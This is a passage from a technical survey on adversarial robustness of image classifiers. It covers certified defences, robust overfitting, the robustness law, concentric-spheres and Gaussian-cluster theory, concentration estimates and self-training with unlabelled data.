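Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common class, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The winner of the vote stays the same within an L2 distance of

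radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the Gaussian curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.87) is about 1.13.

The formula works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so the vote can change only gradually. Moving the image by a distance r changes each of the two Φ⁻¹ values by at most r/σ, no matter how erratic the underlying network is. An attacker can at most lower the larger value by r/σ and raise the smaller by the same amount, so the gap between them cannot close until 2r/σ equals its original size.

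Prach and Lampert used noise with a σ of 1/8. If the votes for an image are split between only two classes, the top class then needs about 87% of them to certify a radius of 36/255. More noise would allow a larger radius for the same share of votes, but it would also hide more of the image.

Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, p₁ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of about 2.5σ. If 100,000 copies all receive the same class, the certified radius is about 3.8σ, so a hundred times as much computation increases the largest certifiable radius by only about half.

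Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that certifying one image usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs. Most evaluations therefore cover at most 1,000 images. A certificate can also be wrong, with a probability typically kept below 0.1%.

| Method | What it changes | Guarantee | Checking one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Training | None | Attacks, which can only reveal failures |
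| 1-Lipschitz network | Network design and loss | Certain, if the software is correct | One run of the network |
| Randomised smoothing | Prediction, and usually training | Holds with a stated probability | Thousands of runs |

### Robust on training images but not on new ones

Prach and Lampert tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks are flexible enough to put a margin around the CIFAR-10 training images. They used a large offset, trained for 3,000 epochs, and left out the random crops and flips that normally make memorisation harder. The networks fitted the training set with near-perfect certified accuracy. One, a plain fully connected network, did so even at an L2 radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius.

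A gap remains when the crops and flips are included. The table compares an ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered images with a 1-Lipschitz network's certified robust accuracy at 36/255, both from Prach and Lampert's experiments.

| | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, accuracy | 100% | 94% | 6 points |
| 1-Lipschitz network, certified robust accuracy | 93% | 62% | 31 points |

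Ordinary training left networks almost as vulnerable on their training images as on new ones. When training enforces a margin, most failures are instead on new images, which makes a lack of examples a plausible explanation.

Another possibility is that the restrictions on a 1-Lipschitz network prevent it from learning patterns that carry over to new images. To check this, Prach and Lampert trained one architecture with different versions of a loss that divides the class scores by their standard deviation plus a constant, t.

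| Constant t | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

With t = 0, multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. The network can then reach a low loss with tiny score margins, so the limit on its slope offers no useful protection. With t = 0.1, small score margins are no longer enough for a low loss. The architecture can achieve good ordinary generalisation or competitive certified accuracy, but no value of t gave good results on both measures. The experiment rules out a general inability to learn from images, but another architecture might generalise better when training enforces a margin.

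Adversarial training has a similar problem, called robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that after a certain point, further training keeps lowering the loss on perturbed training images but raises it on perturbed test images. Stopping early reduced the robust test error on CIFAR-10 from 31.1% to 28.4% at an L2 radius of 128/255. With early stopping, the original form of adversarial training matched the best newer methods of the time. Long runs harm ordinary training much less, as the 4,000-epoch experiment by Soudry and colleagues showed.

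Robust overfitting is still a problem in 2026, and now also limits the size of 1-Lipschitz networks. When Hu and colleagues enlarged a network from 64 million to 256 million parameters, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 71.2% to 73.2% at a radius of 36/255 but fell from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. As they scaled up further, accuracy on unaltered images kept improving while certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to the dataset's small size, so they added artificial training images made by a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

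### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Hu and colleagues report that their LipNeXt networks have higher certified accuracy than earlier 1-Lipschitz networks in almost every comparison. The table shows LipNeXt alongside BRONet, a leading design from 2025, on CIFAR-10. All radii are in L2.

| Network | Generated images | Unaltered accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
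|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At 36/255, adding generated images improved the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 6.0 points, and then doubling the model's size added another 2.5. Among models trained without generated images, an older design called AOL is still the best at 108/255, with 49.0%, but its accuracy on unaltered images is only 71.6%.

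These radii are small. A perturbation of L2 length 36/255, spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values, changes each value by about 0.65 of a brightness step. Even 108/255 is below 0.5, the L2 radius that researchers commonly use for attacks.

ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is harder still. A LipNeXt network with two billion parameters certifies 41.2% of test images at a radius of 36/255, and a separately trained one certifies 22.4% at a radius of 1.

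### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network may also need to be very large to fit its training data with a wide margin. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound for models with p parameters and n training examples in d dimensions. The labels must contain some random noise. If a model fits the labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at least

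L ≳ √(nd/p)

Keeping L at a constant level therefore requires about n·d parameters, whereas just fitting the data takes about n. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, n·d is about 150 million.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a limited slope stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. Gaussian data have this property. If the inputs are randomly labeled +1 or −1, a single function with Lipschitz constant L can rarely output both labels, because it stays close to one value. Its chance of fitting all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters of limited size contains, in effect, about e^p different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

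Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit. Their construction places a smooth bump at every training input. Each bump is as high as the example's label and falls to zero at a distance of 1. Storing one bump takes d numbers for its position and one for its label. The resulting function fits every training example, but it outputs zero at any input that is not close to one of them. A model can therefore have enough parameters and fit the data smoothly without having learned anything useful about new inputs.

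The law thus concerns the size of the model and does not determine how many examples robust learning needs. The size it requires grows with the product of n and d, not exponentially. More data raise the required size, because fitting a larger training set smoothly takes a larger model.

The figure of 150 million is only a rough guide for CIFAR-10:

- Without label noise, a small and smooth classifier could fit the data perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat the hard part of a real task as if it were noise.
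- The factor d depends on isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop this assumption, and their corresponding bound is √(n/p), without the d.
- The relevant dimension may be much lower than 3,072. With the estimate of 20 given earlier, n·d is only one million.
- The proven constants are weak. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version with explicit constants but does not optimise them. Even for Gaussian inputs and the most favourable noise level, putting in the n and d of CIFAR-10 forces L above 1 only for models with fewer than 600 parameters.

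Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model is fragile at every size, while another becomes robust once its parameter count p reaches about n·d.

Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between their law and robust accuracy on new inputs an open problem. Peter extends the law to more kinds of data and to models with several outputs, but these theorems still concern the fit to the training examples. A 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues, which Peter summarises, bears more directly on the input margin. It covers classifiers that fit n examples perfectly and come from a finite family of about e^p members, with p at least n. For these classifiers, the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary is at most of order p/(n√d), so p would have to be about n√d for the distance not to shrink as the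 dimension d grows. This again limits how robust a model of a given size can be, but does not give a number of examples that would make it robust.

More parameters may still help on ImageNet. Bubeck and Sellke speculate that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 36/255 still rose from 40.3% to 41.2% when Hu and colleagues increased its size from one billion parameters to two billion. On CIFAR-10, a shortage of parameters is a less convincing explanation for low certified accuracy. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt already has more parameters than n·d for the 50,000 training images, but it certifies only 73.2% of test images at 36/255.

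## Two concentric spheres: when a tiny error rate still leaves errors close by

Nobody knows the exact boundary between images of cats and images of dogs, so experiments on photographs cannot show how far a network is from the best possible classifier. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduces a problem with a known solution. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere it is on. Points are equally likely to come from either sphere and are spread evenly over it.

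The best boundary is a third sphere halfway between them, with a radius of 1.15. It classifies every input correctly and has an L2 input margin of 0.15 everywhere.

### No errors in 20 million tests

In their main experiment, Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden neurons on spheres in 500 dimensions. Training used 50 million random points, with new ones at each step. The network made no mistakes on 10 million random test points from each sphere, which puts its error rate on each sphere below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

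They also attacked the network while keeping the input on its sphere. After each step in the direction that made the wrong answer more likely, the attack rescaled the point to its original length, so its true class could not change. It found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart. When the input could also move into the space between the spheres, the average distance fell to 0.08, about half of the best possible margin.

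Each misclassified point on the spheres is as likely to occur in the data as any other point on its sphere. This doesn't fit an explanation popular at the time, that adversarial examples lie outside the region the data come from, where a network has had no training.

The number of dimensions matters a great deal. In two dimensions, 100 examples were enough to train a network that made no visible errors on either circle. Gilmer and colleagues could train the ReLU network so that attacks found no errors only up to about 60 dimensions.

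### Five hundred wrong coefficients

To see how a network can be so accurate and still have errors nearby, Gilmer and colleagues analysed a simpler one. Its hidden neurons square their weighted sums, and the output adds up the squares. After a rotation of the axes, which gives the input new coordinates z₁ to z_d, the score is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d z_d² − 1

A positive score means the outer sphere. The boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squashed along its axes, and the coefficients α determine its shape. The network classifies every point correctly if and only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. If α₁ were 1.1, for instance, a point where the inner sphere meets the first axis would score 0.1, so the network would place it on the outer sphere.

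A random point is far from the end of any axis. On the inner sphere the squares z₁² to z_d² add up to 1, and in 500 dimensions each is typically tiny. The score is therefore close to the average coefficient minus 1, and mistakes in individual coefficients cancel out.

Suppose that 250 coefficients are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5. All 500 are outside the permitted range, but their average is 0.8. A typical inner point scores about −0.2 and a typical outer point about 0.35, so the network classifies both correctly. It gets an inner point wrong only if more than five-sixths of the point's squared length lies along the 250 axes with the larger coefficient. Fewer than one random point in 10³⁰ meets this condition. But an attacker can make a point meet it by shifting squared length onto those axes from the other 250, which takes a perturbation of about 0.36 for a typical point.

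When the network was trained on an unlimited supply of new points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the right range and it had no adversarial examples. With a fixed set of one million training points, 394 of the 500 were wrong, but the network still made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻¹¹, but they warn that this relies on a Gaussian approximation far out in the tail, where its accuracy is unclear. In the example with coefficients of 1.1 and 0.5, the same approximation gives about 10⁻¹⁸ when the true figure is below 10⁻³⁰, so the exponent is not reliable.

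Training could even introduce errors into a perfect network. When Gilmer and colleagues started training with every coefficient in the right range, the average loss on test points kept falling, but the worst loss an attack could find rose quickly. After 1,000 steps, the network had adversarial examples. Larger score margins at typical points lower the average cross-entropy, even if some coefficients leave that range.

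A network can also ignore much of the input and still make very few errors. One with 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on spheres in 2,000 dimensions, can respond to at most 1,000 directions, so it cannot classify every point correctly. Its estimated error rates were still only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

### From error rate to distance

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit on the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error on that sphere. The limit applies to every classifier on this problem. Let E be the set of inner-sphere points that a classifier gets wrong, and let μ be the share of the sphere that E covers.

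Errors scattered all over the sphere would be close to everything. The arrangement that keeps them as far away as possible, on average, is a single round cap, according to a 1977 theorem on which the proof relies. The rest is a calculation about caps:

1. The squared coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. In high dimension, any one coordinate is approximately Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.045 for d = 500.
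2. Take the cap of all points whose first coordinate is above a/√d. Its share of the sphere is the probability that a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than a standard deviations.
3. A typical point has a first coordinate close to 0, so it has to move about a/√d to reach the cap.

With Φ⁻¹ again turning a probability into a number of standard deviations, the result is

average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d, approximately

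For an average distance of 0.3 in 500 dimensions, a must be 0.3 × √500, or about 6.7. The probability that a Gaussian variable is at least 6.7 standard deviations above its mean is about 10⁻¹¹, so the error share can be at most about one in a hundred billion.

| Error share on the inner sphere, d = 500 | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
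| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.30 |

Even at an error rate of one in a hundred billion, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is only about a fifth of the distance between two typical points. More generally, an average distance of t requires an error rate of roughly e^(−dt²/2) or less, which for fixed t shrinks exponentially as the dimension d grows. This follows from concentration of measure, the fact that in high dimensions almost all of a sphere lies close to any set that is not exponentially small.

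Trained networks come close to this limit. Gilmer and colleagues compared the quadratic network, the ReLU network described above and a much larger ReLU network with eight layers and over 29 million parameters. They trained each on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 100,000 or an unlimited number of points and measured error rate and distance to the errors at several stages of training. In all three networks, the errors were about as far away as the error rate allowed. So the errors are close because the networks have some errors and the sphere is high-dimensional, not because the boundaries are strangely placed.

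The comparison covers only networks that made errors when tested on 100,000 random points, because the error rate cannot be measured otherwise. The most accurate ReLU network fits less well. Its error rate was below 3 in 10 million, so its errors could have been at an average distance of 0.22 or more, but the attack found them at an average of 0.18.

### When the data requirement is exponential, and when it disappears

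If the error rate falls slowly as data is added, the limit means that closing even a small gap in accuracy takes much more data. In ordinary learning, the usual guarantee for a learner that fits its n training examples perfectly is an error rate proportional to 1/n. Suppose, for simplicity, that the error rate is exactly 1/n and the goal is an average distance of 0.3.

| Dimension d | Largest permitted error share | Examples needed |
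|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.001 | about 700 |
| 500 | 10⁻¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 10²¹ |
| 3,072 | about 10⁻⁶² | about 10⁶² |

Every 15 or so extra dimensions double the number, so it is exponential in the input dimension.

But the argument depends entirely on the assumed error rate, and 1/n is a worst-case guarantee. After one million examples, the quadratic network's estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹, far below 1/n. When it was trained on new points at every step, 50 million in total, it had no errors left, so the limit no longer applied.

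A simpler learner needs almost no data. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, point out that a linear classifier solves the problem if its only input is the point's distance from the centre. One example from each sphere gives the two radii, 1 and 1.3, and a threshold halfway between them separates the spheres perfectly, with the largest possible margin, in any number of dimensions. Two examples are enough because this learner can only choose among spheres around the centre. The quadratic network must learn 500 coefficients and a rotation, and the ReLU network can represent a far greater variety of wrong boundaries.

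A simple classifier can still fail if its assumptions don't suit the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which was accurate and robust on the clustered data studied by Frei and colleagues, fails here. In high dimension, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. The closest training example to a new outer point is therefore usually on the inner sphere, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes. That paper uses the regularity of these distances to build features for a different classifier, and argues that this classifier makes almost no errors on natural or adversarial inputs, even with a modest amount of training data.

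The two-spheres example shows that a highly accurate classifier can still make errors close to points it classifies correctly. The amount of data needed to remove the last errors depends on how well the model family matches the problem, so the example doesn't prove that robust learning needs exponentially much data.

### Theorems that apply to every classifier

Several groups extended the geometric argument beyond spheres in 2018, and some of their results sound as if robustness were impossible. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, consider images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Their theorem for a class c makes two main assumptions:

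- The class has a probability density that never exceeds U_c, where a density of 1 everywhere would mean that its images are spread evenly over the whole cube.
- The classifier labels every point in the cube and assigns class c to at most half of the volume.

If x is a random image from class c, then with a probability of at least

1 − U_c × (1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε))

the classifier either gets x wrong or outputs another class at some point within an L2 distance of ε. Here Φ(a) is the probability that a Gaussian variable is at most a standard deviations above its mean.

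The proof has the same structure as the calculation for the sphere. The points that the classifier does not assign to class c fill at least half of the cube. Extending this region by ε in every direction leaves a volume of at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε) uncovered. An image is safe only if it lies in the uncovered part, and since the density is at most U_c, the probability of that is at most U_c times the uncovered volume.

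If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U_c is 2. At least 79% of images are then misclassified or vulnerable at the common L2 radius of 0.5, and at least 98% at a radius of 1. The dimension does not appear in the formula, although the diagonal of the cube has a length of √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10. The same bound holds for L∞, but at the usual radius of 8/255 it guarantees this for only about 6% of images.

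The guarantee is much weaker when the classes are compact. If each class occupied a smaller cube, half as wide in every direction, its volume would be 2⁻³⁰⁷² and U_c would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The formula would then give no guarantee for perturbations shorter than about 26, roughly fifty times the common radius.

The theorem's definition of an adversarial example does not require the true class to stay the same at the nearby point. When two classes touch, as in the half-and-half case, some small perturbations change the true class, and a classifier should change its output in response.

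Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, avoid this problem by counting only points where the classifier disagrees with the true class. They prove that, for data from any concentrated space, a classifier with some errors has errors close to almost every input. A space is concentrated if, for every set that holds at least half of the probability, all but a tiny share α(b) of the probability lies within a small distance b of that set.

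Suppose that a classifier's error share is larger than α(b), but that the set S of inputs more than b away from any error makes up at least half of the space. By concentration, all but at most α(b) of the space lies within b of S. Since the errors take up more than α(b), some error must lie within b of S, which contradicts the definition of S. So more than half of the inputs are within b of an error. Applying concentration again to this larger set shows that nearly all inputs are within 2b of an error.

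For many standard distributions, Mahloujifar and colleagues show that a constant error rate, such as 1%, puts errors within a distance of order 1/√d of almost every input, on a scale where the typical input has a length of about 1. The distance still tends to zero as d grows for any error rate that does not shrink exponentially with d. These theorems do not apply to a classifier with no errors, such as the one whose decision boundary is the sphere of radius 1.15. They therefore leave robustness possible, but only with extreme accuracy.

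Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, tried to connect the theory to real images. They assume that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns random Gaussian numbers into an image. Concentration holds for the Gaussian numbers, so a small change to them changes any classifier's answer. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, more than 80% of images are within a distance of 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. Like the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, this one does not require the true class to stay the same.

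The distance is small compared with the picture only if L is small and the list of random numbers is long. Fawzi and colleagues estimated this distance for CIFAR-10 with a generator that uses 100 random numbers. The table gives the perturbation size, relative to the length of a typical image, within which a quarter of the images change class.

| | Relative perturbation size |
|---|---|
| Upper limit for any classifier | 0.10 |
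| Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.0020 |
| Wide ResNet with ordinary training | 0.0002 |

For a CIFAR-10 image of length 28, the upper limit is an L2 distance of about 2.8. That is more than five times the radius of 0.5 at which current classifiers are still far from robust, so this limit does not explain their failures. Bubeck and colleagues also doubt the smoothness assumption. They suggest that a generator for real images may need a very large L, because people seem to recognise images robustly. A very large L would make the limit weaker still.

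### How concentrated real images are

Whether these results apply to photographs depends on how spread out the photographs are, not just on how many pixels they have. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the dimension, but it also doubles the L2 length of both the images and the perturbation needed to fool all classifiers, so the fundamental limit does not change relative to the L2 length of the image.

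They then compared CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions, to images of digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that photographs are more varied than digits and so have a lower U_c, which would make the theoretical limit stricter. But nobody can compute U_c for photographs, and weaker training on the harder dataset could also explain the difference. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

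MNIST does not behave like a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues cut the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most, and found a set that contains 1% of the digits but is far from the rest.

| MNIST | Error share | Average L2 distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Set chosen by Gilmer and colleagues | 1% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
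| Another group's more robust network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The distances for the two networks come from attacks, so the true values may be smaller. Even at the measured distances, the ordinary network's errors are several times closer than its error rate requires. For the digits, distance also depends heavily on the direction of the cut. A similar cut across a direction in which the digits hardly vary contained only one digit in 10,000, but the other digits were on average 0.084 away from the region it cut off. On a sphere, all directions are alike, and rarer errors of this shape are always farther away.

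*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) turned this kind of search into a general method for finding a set that holds a given share of the data and has as little of the rest as possible within ε of it. The resulting estimate of concentration provably approaches the true value as the number of samples and the complexity of the candidate sets increase together. In most of the settings tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best robust networks of the time had much higher robust error than concentration required.

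Later work found even less concentration. For CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 8/255, the 2019 method had found an error set within that distance of 18.1% of the images. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott and colleagues (2021) searched error sets that lie on one side of a flat boundary. With the same minimum error on unaltered images, they found one within that distance of only 6.3%. Concentration therefore permits a robust accuracy of about 93.7%, around 20 points above the best network on RobustBench. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

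These estimates ignore the images' labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the labels are essential for working out the real limit, so 93.7% may be too optimistic. The figure also relies on a purely theoretical classifier that gives the true label everywhere except in the chosen error set. Prescott and colleagues note that a learner may or may not be able to find this classifier without knowing the true labels in advance.

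## Two Gaussian clusters: robustness costs more data, but not exponentially more

The limits from concentration apply to a trained classifier regardless of how many examples it was trained on. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many examples robust learning needs. They found a simple problem in which it needs more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the method, but the number needed grows only as the square root of the input dimension.

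The data form two clouds around opposite centres, θ and −θ. Each example has a class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x, which is yθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. The centre θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise can be much larger, because σ may grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which is about 7.4 for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions.

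### Accurate after one example, robust after several

The learner multiplies each training input by its label, which turns every example into θ plus noise. It then averages the results and uses the average as the weights w of a linear classifier.

Suppose d is 3,072, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is half of d^(1/4), or about 3.7. In any single coordinate, the noise has a standard deviation about 3.7 times the size of the signal, but the score w·x adds up all the coordinates. For a new positive point, the signal contributes θ·θ = 3,072 to the score. The noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about 820. A classifier trained on a single example therefore misclassifies only about one new point in 10,000.

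An attacker with an L∞ radius of ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, and the noise in the weights does not cancel in this sum of absolute values. The L1 norm is about 9,450 for w and 3,072 for θ. The typical L∞ input margin is therefore 3,072/9,450, or about 0.33, compared with 1 for a classifier with θ as its weights.

Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. With the same numbers as before, this gives:

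| Training examples | Typical L∞ input margin | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | about 2% |
| 2 | 0.44 | about 26% |
| 4 | 0.59 | about 85% |
| 10 | 0.79 | over 99.9% |

While noise dominates the weights, ‖w‖₁ is roughly 0.8 × d × σ/√n. The typical score is d, so it exceeds the attacker's ε‖w‖₁ only if

n > 0.64 × ε²σ²

Since σ² is proportional to √d, the number of examples needed for robustness grows as ε²√d. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples d but only doubles this number. One example is enough for an accurate classifier at any d.

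### The theorem, and why no method can avoid it

Schmidt and colleagues prove a bound in each direction. The constants c and c′ do not depend on d or ε.

- **Enough examples:** for ε between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, averaging c′ε²√d examples very likely gives a robust error of at most 1%. Below that range, one example is enough.
- **Too few examples:** with at most cε²√d / ln d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d).

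No such theorem could prove an error above one half, because a classifier that always gives the same answer is correct on one of the two classes under any attack.

The second bound covers non-linear classifiers and methods with unlimited computing power. In the proof, the centre θ is drawn at random and estimated from n training examples. The coordinates of the best estimate have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)). For one example and the noise level above, that is about 0.26, compared with about 1 for the coordinates of θ itself.

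If every coordinate of this guess is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the guess from each positive input and add it to each negative one. To anyone who has seen only the training examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than chance. The attacker uses one perturbation per class, which depends on the training examples but not on the classifier. The factor ln d appears because even the largest of the d coordinates must be below ε.

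On the two concentric spheres, a learner that considered only the distance from the centre needed just two examples. No choice of classifier helps in the same way for the Gaussian clusters, because the examples contain too little information about θ.

For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55, which describes how fast the data requirement grows, not how many images are needed. With the constants in the proofs, 222 training examples are enough at this dimension when ε = ¼ and the noise is low (σ at most d^(1/4)/32). The lower bound at this dimension is less than one example, so it doesn't show that more than one is needed. At the noise level of the worked example, the bound exceeds one training example only above about 90 million dimensions.

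Schmidt and colleagues also give two reasons the bound might not apply to real images. The noise in real images may be much smaller than d^(1/4), or an algorithm may work well for the centres that occur in practice and badly for most others. Such an algorithm would need some built-in knowledge about images, like that of a convolutional network.

### Rounding the pixels

A second model shows how much the result depends on the kind of noise. Every coordinate is now +1 or −1, and the two classes have exactly opposite patterns. Each coordinate of an example matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ and has the opposite sign otherwise.

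If τ is one-sixth and d is 3,072, each coordinate is right two-thirds of the time, and one example again very likely gives a linear classifier with an error below 1%. But beyond an L∞ radius of 3τ, or 0.5, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one-sixth, no matter how much data it is trained on. When the radius is a smaller multiple of τ and τ is proportional to d^(−1/4), the number of examples needed to learn a robust linear classifier grows as √d, up to a logarithmic factor.

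The gap disappears if the classifier first replaces each coordinate with its sign, +1 or −1. An attacker who can change each coordinate by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so this step restores the original input. The classifier learned from one example then has the same error with or without an attack.

MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues tried something similar on them by replacing a network's first layer with two fixed filters. One filter outputs zero for any pixel that was black before the attack, and the other for any pixel that was white. With these filters, the network needed far fewer training images to reach the same robust accuracy. Even without adversarial training, it nearly matched the best results of the time at a radius of 0.1. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

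### Training on parts of real datasets

Schmidt and colleagues started from a large gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images in CIFAR-10. Even under attack, an adversarially trained network classified nearly all the training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images, which was then the best published figure. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90% and the gap was small.

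They then trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. The subsets ranged from about a thousand images to the full training sets, and each contained the smaller ones. The attack radii went up to 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. For each subset and attack radius, they kept the best result over several training radii and, on SVHN, two network sizes.

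On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took considerably more images than reaching it without an attack. Only SVHN was large enough to show ordinary accuracy levelling off, and robust accuracy was still rising after that point.

These experiments support the claim that robustness needs more data, but they cannot test the √d law, because the dimension was the same for every subset of a dataset and the datasets differed in many other ways. The results also come from adversarial training of particular networks, and the MNIST filters showed that a different network can need far less data.

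### Extra examples without labels

The additional examples in the Gaussian model serve to average out the noise, which hardly requires knowing their classes. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for a procedure called self-training:

1. Average the label times the input over a few labelled examples. This gives a rough first classifier.
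2. Let this classifier guess the labels of many unlabelled examples. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Average the pseudo-label times the input over the unlabelled examples, and use the result as the final weights.

Suppose a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong. Two-thirds of the examples then contribute +θ to the average and one-third contribute −θ, so the signal averages to θ/3. Dividing the weights by three does not move the boundary, so the mistakes only weaken the signal relative to the noise. With enough unlabelled examples, the noise becomes small even compared with θ/3, and the final weights point almost exactly along θ.

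Carmon and colleagues set the noise so that n₀ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary error of at most one-third. Their guarantees, compared below, hold when ε²√(d/n₀) is large enough.

| Goal | Labelled examples | Unlabelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error of at most 1/3 | n₀ | none |
| Robust error of at most 0.1%, labels only | n₀ × 4ε²√(d/n₀) | none |
| Robust error of at most 0.1%, self-training | n₀ | n₀ × 288ε²√(d/n₀) |

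In this comparison, the constant factor in the number of examples needed is 72 times larger for self-training, but the number grows with d at the same rate, and only the unlabelled data has to grow. If half of the unlabelled examples are pure noise that belongs to neither class, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many unlabelled examples in total.

Two other groups, Uesato and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues, independently studied unlabelled data in the same model in 2019. According to Carmon and colleagues, Uesato's group also used self-training, while Zhai's group used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most. In the Gaussian model, this direction runs along the line through the two centres. The learner can find this line from unlabelled examples and needs labels only to tell which end belongs to which class.

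For neural networks, Carmon and colleagues used ordinary training in the first step and robust training in the last. They chose ordinary training for the first step because it produces the most accurate pseudo-labels. They collected 500,000 extra pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 was taken from. A classifier selected 50,000 likely pictures for each of the ten classes, and they removed any that were too close to a test image.

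The baseline was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output when the input moves by at most ε. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training method | Extra images | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
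| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

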